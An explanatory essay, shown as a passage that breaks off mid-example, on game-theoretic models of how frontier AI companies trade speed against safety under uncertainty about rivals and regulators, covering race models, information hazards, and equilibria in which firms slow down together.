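# Racing and safety investment in AI companies under uncertainty about rivals and regulators

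## What a developer knows and does not know when it chooses its speed

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. In December 2026 the main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with Chinese developers some months behind them. Each divides limited time, computing power and skilled staff between making its next model more capable and safety investment, which means testing models for dangerous behaviour, guarding them against theft, or holding a project back until that work has caught up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), treats this decision as a choice of speed, from a full pause to an all-out race. Racing means advancing capabilities as fast as possible, with some loss of safety, and pacing means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work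 can match.

Delaying puts a developer at a serious disadvantage because the leaders are close together. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model (the first, large-scale stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its makers intend). In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and where their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Six weeks is half the lead over a rival three months behind. But the rival may be further back or may also be slowing down, in which case the developer gives up much less of its lead.

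### Four unknowns

A developer can test its rivals' public models, but not their unreleased ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. A competitor could infer from this that Anthropic had a strong model, but not how strong it was in other fields or how long Anthropic had had it. The deployment lag, the time between building a capability internally and rivals being able to see it, therefore leaves every developer unsure of the capability gap, how far the leader is ahead of the next company.

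Rivals' intentions are harder still to observe. The heads of the four largest labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, but *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) left open whether they agreed on what "slow" means and whether they would follow through. Some of the companies' own employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. If people inside a firm cannot predict what its leaders will do, its competitors have even less information to judge by.

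A developer also does not know what rules are coming or how strictly regulators will enforce them. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, has publicized the opposite argument, that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an early outline of possible legislation, including speed limits and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer). A company planning a training run for next year cannot know which of these positions will prevail, or whether the resulting rules will bind its rivals as tightly as itself.

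Finally, nobody knows how dangerous the technology is, and well-informed people disagree widely. Amodei writes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills think the problem of controlling the strongest models is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new ones.

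Some of these doubts are strategic uncertainty, which means not knowing what other decision-makers will do, as distinct from not knowing facts about nature. This clearly includes rivals' intentions. It also includes future rules, because legislators and regulators make choices too, partly in response to the companies. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. A rival's capability is a present fact that the rival knows and others do not. Game theorists call this incomplete information, a situation in which a player does not know another player's capabilities, aims or payoffs. A rival's capability still matters strategically because it affects what the rival will do.

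Only part of the technology's danger is a fact about nature. Amodei rejects the view that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build. If that is right, a developer that fears a shared disaster has reason to care both about how much care a given system needs, which is a question about nature, and about how much care a rival will take, which is a strategic question. A shared disaster is one that harms all developers, whichever of them caused it.

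### Games, payoffs and beliefs

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's outcome depends on what all of them choose. A theorist describes a game by listing the players, the options open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, which can include profit, reputation, concern for the public or anything else the player cares about. A belief is the probability a player assigns to something it does not know, such as another player's choice. The standard assumption is that a rational player multiplies each option's possible payoffs by their probabilities, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total.

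On one influential view, dealing with other people's actions requires no further kind of rationality. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), treats those actions as facts about an uncertain world, like chance events and natural disasters. In his view, other people's aims matter to a decision-maker only because they help predict what those people will do.

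An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It need not be good for anyone, and a game can have more than one equilibrium.

Suppose two equally placed developers each choose once, at the same time, between pacing and racing. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 4 | 0 |
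| **Race** | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Which game the developers are playing depends on the cell with two numbers in it. If the value is 3, a developer that races past a pacing rival does worse than if both had paced, perhaps because the extra market share does not make up for the extra danger. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers restraint if confident that the other will also show it. It is also called the stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria. If both pace, neither gains by switching to racing (3 instead of 4), and if both race, neither gains by switching to pacing (0 instead of 2).

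The better option depends on the probability *p* that the developer assigns to its rival pacing. Pacing has an expected payoff of 4*p*. Racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Pacing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which happens when *p* is above 2/3, and the two options are equal when *p* is exactly 2/3.

If racing past a pacing rival yields 5 instead of 3, it becomes the developer's best outcome, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The expected payoff of racing rises to 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds pacing's 4*p* for any probability *p* that the rival paces. Racing is better by 1 if the rival paces and by 2 if the rival races, so the developer does not need to estimate *p*. In the only equilibrium, both race and get 2, though both would prefer the 4 they would get if both paced.

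| Chance that the rival paces | Pacing | Racing, assurance game | Racing, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 2/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 9/10 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The figure of 2/3 applies only to this example. Compared with racing, a developer that paces loses 2 if the rival races and gains 1 if the rival paces, so it needs odds of two to one that the rival will pace. If the payoff from pacing against a racer were 1 instead of 0, even odds would be enough.

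A developer with no idea what its rival will choose could treat both possibilities as equally likely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes. Racing is then the better choice if its two payoffs add up to more than the two for pacing, as they do here (3 + 2 against 4 + 0). Game theorists call the racing equilibrium "risk-dominant" in that case. Racing is also better in the worst case, where it yields 2 and pacing yields 0. But judging only by the worst case suits poker better than an assurance game, because a rival here does not want the other side to do badly.

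A developer can race even though it would much prefer that everyone held back. With the assurance payoffs and a 60 per cent belief that its rival will pace, racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and pacing 2.4. If both developers hold that belief, both race, and each sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to be wary. This looks the same from outside as the prisoner's dilemma, but the remedies differ. Giving both sides good reason to trust each other is enough in the assurance game, whereas trust does not change what a player chooses in a prisoner's dilemma played once, so a remedy there has to change the payoffs or let the players respond to each other over time.

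### A rival of unknown type

The example assumes that each developer knows which game it is in. Often a developer will not know, because it cannot see how much its rival values winning. This was a serious obstacle for game theory until the 1960s, because a player's choice depends on what it thinks its rival wants, on what it thinks its rival thinks *it* wants, and so on without end.

The economist John Harsanyi found a way around the regress in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). In one of his examples, two firms compete on price, and neither has precise information about the other's costs or financial resources. Harsanyi imagines that a lottery before play begins assigns each firm a "type", which consists of its costs, its resources and what it knows about its competitor. Each firm learns only its own type, but both know the odds of the lottery.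 This replaces the endless chain of guesses with one set of probabilities, so the ordinary tools of game theory apply again.

Harsanyi distinguishes three main kinds of incomplete information: players may not know what their actions will produce, what the others want, or what the others can do. A frontier developer faces all three. Harsanyi also shows that the other kinds can be modeled as uncertainty about payoffs. For example, a rival that lacks the computing power for a certain training run is equivalent to one that could attempt it but would suffer a ruinous loss.

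Applying the method to the two developers makes restraint look more fragile than before. Suppose 60 per cent of developers are "cautious", with the assurance payoffs, and 40 per cent are "driven", with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Driven developers always race, so a cautious developer's chance of meeting one that paces is at most 60 per cent. This is below the two-thirds needed to make pacing worthwhile, so the cautious developer races too. In 36 out of 100 pairings, both developers are cautious and would prefer mutual restraint, but they race because neither knows that the other is cautious. If the cautious share rises above two-thirds, there is also an equilibrium in which cautious developers pace, but everybody racing remains an equilibrium.

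Both developers can still race even if one learns that the other is cautious. If the first knows for certain that the second is cautious, but the second thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the first is, the second races out of distrust. The first can foresee this, so it races too.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, study how far such doubt can spread, and borrow the term "reverberant doubt" to describe it. In their model, many players decide whether to contribute to a common project that succeeds only if a large enough share of them join. The players' costs differ very slightly, and each knows only its own. A player whose cost lies right at the dividing line between joining and staying out regards every possible level of participation as equally likely. This holds however small the differences become, so a player can be almost certain of the facts and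 still doubt what the others will do. As a result, if the project needs two-thirds of the players, each will join only when its cost is below one-third of the benefit. With two developers, the equivalent belief is an even chance that the rival paces, and at those odds the assurance payoffs favour racing by 2.5 to 2.

It is unclear how well this carries over to AI companies. Harsanyi's basic construction requires both players to know the odds of the lottery. Firms in an old industry may know them roughly from long experience with one another. There are few frontier developers, and there is no record of how earlier companies behaved with systems this capable. Two developers could start with quite different estimates of the odds. Harsanyi extends the theory to cover this case, but the result is much less tidy.

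### Private interest, public interest and managers' beliefs

Racing is rational for a firm if it has the highest expected payoff given that firm's aims and beliefs. It may still be bad for the public, whose payoffs are not in the table. If a third party lost 10 whenever both developers raced, neither developer would have any reason to choose differently. Fudenberg and Koh deliberately assume that firms count only their own lost profits in a disaster, and they note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted losses to society. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a similar gap between private and public interests among companies that use AI agents. When checking an agent's output costs more than a firm can afford, deploying it unchecked can become "privately rational" while the risk falls on society.

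Even two developers that each wanted only to benefit humanity could face a prisoner's dilemma if they disagreed about which of them would do it better, because the dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, not the motives behind them. Mutual restraint does not necessarily serve the public interest. Sacks suspects that the companies' calls for pacing are a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that shield the leading firms.

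The models alone are not enough to determine what a firm's managers actually believed. Harsanyi defines a player's subjective probabilities through the player's own choices, so in his theory a belief is whatever probability would explain those choices. An observer can sometimes infer that probability from what a developer does. If a developer with the assurance payoffs paces, it is acting as though its rival will pace with probability 2/3 or more. Racing is much weaker evidence of a developer's beliefs, because the developer may distrust its rival, or it may have the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and trust its rival completely.

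Managers' own words are useful but limited evidence of what they believe. Amodei writes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but also that rivals copy good practices once job candidates start citing those practices as a reason for choosing Anthropic. Taken at face value, this means he believes competitors respond to restraint, which bears directly on *p*. But competitors, legislators and investors read such essays, and a chief executive has reasons to influence all of them.

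## The view that competition drives safety down, and how knowledge of rivals changes it

The pace-or-race games above leave out how close the developers are to each other. An extra month of testing could lose a company its lead if it is only a few weeks ahead, but not if it is a year ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this pressure, and economists still build on it. In the model, competition leads teams to cut back on safety, and the danger often grows when teams know more about one another's abilities.

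### Capability, safety and enmity

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

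A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whichever team caused it. If another team wins and its system works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity could come from lost profit or a belief that the rival would use the technology badly.

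The higher the maximum capability µ, the more ability counts compared with recklessness, because dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, a weak team usually cannot catch a strong one, however reckless it is. If they range only from 0 to 0.5, the least careful team has a good chance of winning.

### When everyone's capability is public

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level below *s* − *D*. Overtaking therefore earns the follower just under *s* − *D*, while letting the leader win earns it (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower overtakes if

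*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

When the leader's safety is at or below *D*/*e*, the follower has no reason to undercut it. The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The table shows the calculation for a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5.

| Leader's safety | Follower's payoff from overtaking (just under) | Follower's payoff from letting the leader win | Follower's choice |
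|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Overtake |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Overtake |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Stay behind |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Stay behind |

With a lead of 0.2, the leader settles on a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 0.6. The follower's safety level is 0.2, which ties it with the leader, so it would win if the leader became any more careful. Halving the lead to 0.1 halves the leader's safety level and raises the chance of disaster to 0.8. Two equally capable teams take no precautions, and a lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

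Both teams would be better off if both chose complete safety. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could then lower its safety to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8, so trust alone does not solve the problem, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When teams know less

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, and both set safety at the same fraction *k* of their capability. A team with capability *x* then scores (1 − *k*)*x* and wins if its rival is less capable, which has probability *x*/µ. Cutting safety by a small amount *δ* raises its chance of winning by *δ*/((1 − *k*)µ), and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level, or *ekx*. The cut also adds *δ* of risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of *δx*/µ. The expected gain and loss are equal when *k* =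 1/(1 + *e*). Each team therefore chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams are more careful.

In the last case, no team knows even its own capability. With two teams, each wins half the time, so the same small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by *δ*/µ and the chance of disaster by *δ*/2. This gives a safety level of µ/(2*e*), again capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the AI research of 2013, when groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A developer in 2026 can test its own models, so the more relevant question is what happens when rivals' capabilities become known too.

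The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability µ | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

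Complete ignorance is never the most dangerous condition. A team that does not know its own strength cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it, so it cuts fewer. The last two columns show that publishing everyone's capabilities raises the risk in some rows and lowers it in others. The next table helps show why by comparing individual pairs of teams, with enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1.

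| Capabilities of leader and follower | Winner's safety, own capability known | Winner's safety, both known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The strong leader with a strong rival is fairly careful while it can assume that most rivals are weaker, but it cuts its safety by a third when it learns how close its rival is. The weak leader becomes more careful when it learns that its rival is even weaker. A lead of 0.8 is large enough for the leader to be completely safe.

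Public knowledge of capabilities becomes relatively more dangerous as µ rises. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which with two teams means that both are weak. The probability of that falls with the square of µ. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from a close race between the top two teams, and the probability of a close race falls only in proportion to µ. At an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a higher risk under public knowledge once µ is above about 1.67. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm by spreading.

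### More competitors and more enmity

Lower enmity makes losing to a rival less bad, so it reduces the risk whenever the risk is above zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Later sections cover sharing the winner's gains, which also makes losing less bad.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the top two are more likely to be close, and the risk in the table under public information rises from 0.12 to 0.27 when µ is 4. When teams know only their own capability, the effect depends on µ. The risk rises from 0.56 to 0.72 when µ is 1, but falls slightly when µ is 4, because five teams are very unlikely to all be weak.

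Recent work on firms mostly finds that more competitors mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though achieving artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago News that they do so "because other firms are racing" (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). A firm that stays out would suffer from the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

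Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, but only by assuming that adding labs does not change the industry's total risk at a given level of research. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of risk of its own, individual labs may slow down as others join, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

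### When a small lead does not decide the race

In the 2013 model the higher score always wins, even by a hair. This gives close rivals an enormous reason to cut corners, because the smallest cut can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep the rest of the model but let luck play a part. A player whose score is ahead by *L* wins with probability

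1 / (1 + exp(−*mL*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 0 the outcome is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6, and 98 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race turns into the one in the 2013 model.

The players in the model are states developing a dangerous military technology, but the mathematics also applies to firms because it uses only capabilities, payoffs and beliefs. An earlier version of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, uses the general term "actors". The later discussion of how democracies and autocracies differ does not apply to firms.

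There is no simple general formula for the safety levels when capabilities are public, but the case of two equally capable rivals is easy to work out. If both choose safety *s*, each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount *δ* raises a player's chance of winning by *mδ*/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. The extra risk costs *δ*/2. Setting the two equal gives

*s* = 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1.

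With enmity of 0.9, equal rivals choose a safety level of 0.11 when *m* is 20, 0.37 when it is 6, and complete safety when it is 2. In the 2013 model, they take no precautions at all. So the most dangerous situation in that model, where rivals know they are equally matched, can be completely safe if luck matters enough.

Revealing capabilities can make players more or less careful, depending on how far apart they are. If they learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little to gain from recklessness and the stronger one has little to fear. If they learn that they are close, they may cut safety drastically to win. This second effect depends heavily on *m*, because a small cut in safety changes the odds most when rivals are close. As *m* falls, close rivals quickly become careful again. When capabilities are private, a weak player never learns that it has no real chance of winning,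 so it keeps taking risks and its behaviour changes more slowly as *m* falls.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition at *m* = 6. Below that, publishing capabilities makes the race safer. This threshold is specific to the example, in which the two conditions are about equally dangerous under the 2013 formulas, with a chance of disaster of about 0.49 in each. One earlier result still holds: knowing nothing at all is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

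Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of that race. Information had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a delayed satellite programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the mechanism, so the cases are weak evidence that it is common. The missile case also fits the model poorly, because players in the model know the true odds, whereas the Air Force was badly wrong about the Soviet lead.

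It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI companies is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one and players know how to turn resources into progress, and low decisiveness when nobody knows which approach will work. Training a larger version of a familiar model fits the first case, and searching for a new method fits the second. Players act on how decisive they believe the race is, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the risk even if it is wrong. By the same logic, a developer that grows more confident that extra computing power will produce the next advance has more reason to cut corners on safety when a rival is close.

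### Warnings that reveal progress

Both models take how much the players know as given, but real companies choose what to reveal, and a safety warning can reveal more to competitors than the company would like. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders prepare, but rivals also learned from it that Anthropic had a model able to find such vulnerabilities.

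*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has verified evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing leads outsiders to take protective measures. A rival also learns that the danger is real, which makes rushing less attractive, and that the lab is probably advanced, which makes catching up more valuable. If the lab's lead is insurmountable, learning of it instead discourages the rival, much as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

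Suppose 60 per cent of labs with such evidence are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the sender is at least 50 per cent likely to be advanced. A warning is worth 1 to any lab, before subtracting the cost of preparing it, which varies. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 2 and a less advanced lab loses 1.

If the rival sped up after every warning, advanced labs would stay silent. Warnings would then come only from less advanced labs, which the rival has no reason to chase. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after a quarter of warnings. An advanced lab then expects to gain 0.5 from warning and a less advanced lab 0.75, so advanced labs warn two-thirds as often as less advanced ones. Half of all warnings come from advanced labs, which makes the rival indifferent between speeding up and keeping to its plan.

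If a subsidy doubles the value of a warning to 2, labs issue twice as many warnings and the rival speeds up after half of them, which quadruples the amount of acceleration. Half the warnings still come from advanced labs, so a regulator that looked only at the number and quality of published warnings would miss the extra racing.

Even so, Ding's results do not favour silence. A lab whose sole motive for warning is to reduce the risk of a shared accident will warn only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Such voluntary warnings therefore lower the expected risk overall, though this is no longer guaranteed if outside rewards also influence the lab's decision. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can also sharply reduce the chance that a public warning sets off a chase.

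There is little evidence that AI companies respond in this way. After Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave trusted users access to its own cybersecurity models, but it had run that programme since February, and Ding notes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether one company's decision affected the other's. OpenAI also reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In that case a company clearly did speed up because of news about someone else's progress, but this is weak evidence about safety, since a company can put more people and computing power on a mathematical problem without weakening any precaution.

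Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead of the others, and each lab's research moves the whole industry forward, so each bears the full danger that its own work adds. Labs therefore slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Real releases fall well short of this ideal because they arrive late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read them too. The result still narrows the claim that information is hazardous, because the danger is clearest when a lab learns that a rival is close without also getting its discoveries.

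### One choice, one winner, a fixed trade-off and no regulator

Both race models have each team choose its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues describe the outcome as the end of a ratchet, in which teams keep cutting their precautions in response to one another. Teams could also respond to each other's restraint, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that the 2013 game cannot capture this because it is static. In a race that unfolds over time, a firm may stop because it expects its rival to see this and stop as well. Information about a rival's actions can then make restraint possible, even where information about its capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Companies have only partial access to both kinds of information, since they see a rival's new capabilities after a deployment lag.

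*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race over many rounds and changes who bears the risk. Participants that ignore safety move faster and save money, but they may suffer a disaster that wipes out their own gains. A careless participant can harm a careful one only by winning the race. This assumption fits a scandal or an accident that ruins one company, but the 2013 assumption is better for a disaster that harms everybody.

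The models are too optimistic in one respect because they assume a single winner, when a company in second place can also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, players become less careful. Each now gets only part of the benefit of its own safety, while safety slows it down just as much. If winner and loser matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and nobody knows their own capability, players choose only 55 per cent of the safety they would choose if only the winner's precautions counted, provided that amount was below the maximum.

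However, competition does not always make companies hurry, because they can sometimes do well by entering a market second. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long because each hopes to learn from its rivals' experience.

In the 2013 model, each step towards complete safety reduces capability by the same amount, and teams know exactly how much safety they gain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, argues that developers have to measure these trade-offs in realistic conditions, and that some design choices improve both safety and capability. It gives the example of models that reason in writing before they answer, which perform better and are easier to oversee. Developers do not have to sacrifice speed for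 such a precaution, so competition gives them no reason to drop it.

Other precautions do slow development, and more resources will not necessarily improve safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that making computing power cheaper can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a cautious player to invest less in safety research when unsure whether it works, because the player would certainly lose speed but might not become safer.

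Finally, neither race model includes a regulator, but a simple one is easy to add. In the earlier example, the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 0.6. If the law requires both companies to have a safety level of at least 0.5, the follower can't beat a leader at 0.7, because it would have to go below 0.5. The leader can therefore raise its safety to 0.7 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to 0.3. If the same law binds only the leader, the result is worse than having no law. The follower gets 0.25 by letting a leader at 0.5 win and almost 0.3 by overtaking it, so it overtakes, and the chance of disaster rises to just over 0.7.

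## The view that fear of a shared disaster can make firms slow down by themselves

In a race that unfolds over time, companies can slow down together and speed up again if one of them does. Some company leaders say they would welcome a joint slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied "I think so." Amodei also preferred that outcome but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

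In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms that care only about profit can slow down without an agreement or government intervention. This can happen if the danger is large enough compared with the profit from moving fast and if each firm soon finds out what the other is doing.

### Speed, safety and danger

Each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so two units of time at full speed add two units of capability. A safety threshold marks how much capability the world's safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Pacing along the threshold means developing at exactly *g*.

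Disaster cannot happen while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at a rate called the hazard, which stays level or rises as the leader's capability gets further ahead of safety. Only the leader's capability affects the hazard, but a disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

Until then, a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability), with *α* greater than *β* and both above zero.

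A firm's own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, but both firms earn more if they advance together. A firm's payoff is

∫ exp(−*rt* − Λ(*t*)) × profit(*t*) d*t*,

where *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future profit and Λ(*t*) is the hazard that has built up by time *t*. The chance of getting that far without a disaster is exp(−Λ(*t*)).

Suppose the firms are level and at the threshold. If both pace forever, their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*) and no disaster happens. Pacing is then worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) per unit of current profit. If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate *α* − *β*, but the danger may change during the race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard, *λ*, as the constant hazard that would give the race the same value. Racing is then worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) per unit of current profit.

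### What slowing down costs

If a firm slows from full speed to *g* and its rival does not, the growth rate of the firm's profit falls by (1 − *g*)*α*. If the rival also slows to *g*, the growth rate falls by only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's progress takes less profit away from the firm. These two amounts are the cutoffs in the paper's main theorem.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
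|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only |

The theorem concerns strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold, and that are best replies from every possible position. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails because either firm can break away and race forever. The worst its rival can do is race too, which adds no danger because the firm that broke away is already at the front. That firm therefore gets at least the value of a mutual race, which in this region exceeds the value of pacing, so no threat can deter it.

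Between the cutoffs, a firm that abandons pacing to race loses if its rival responds by racing too, because a mutual race is worth less than mutual pacing. But a firm also loses if it slows down while its rival never does. Mutual racing and mutual pacing are therefore both self-sustaining, and the theory does not predict which will occur.

Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is slightly ahead gains by slowing down, even against a rival that always races. While it leads, its own speed determines the danger, so it can remove the risk by staying at the threshold until the rival catches up. This short period of safety is worth more than the lost growth. Racing from every position therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

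The "pacing only" result is narrower than it sounds, however. A firm level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival will advance the frontier anyway. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in a version of the model where capabilities are hidden, two firms that start level can still race at any level of risk if each expects the other to race whatever happens.

### The same slowdown with two endings

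The paper's main example has *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so both mutual pacing and mutual racing are possible. Mutual pacing is worth 0.4 (1/2.5), and mutual racing is worth 0.3448 (1/2.9).

Suppose one firm is at the safety threshold and the other is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to half speed while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays constant meanwhile, because the gain from its own progress (2 × 1/2) equals the loss from its rival's (1 × 1). This period is worth (1 − *e*^−0.6)/3, or 0.1504, and a unit of value at its end is worth *e*^−0.6, or 0.5488, at the start.

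| Leader's first move | What happens next | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Both race | 0.3448 |
| Slow down until level | Both race | 0.1504 + 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.3396 |
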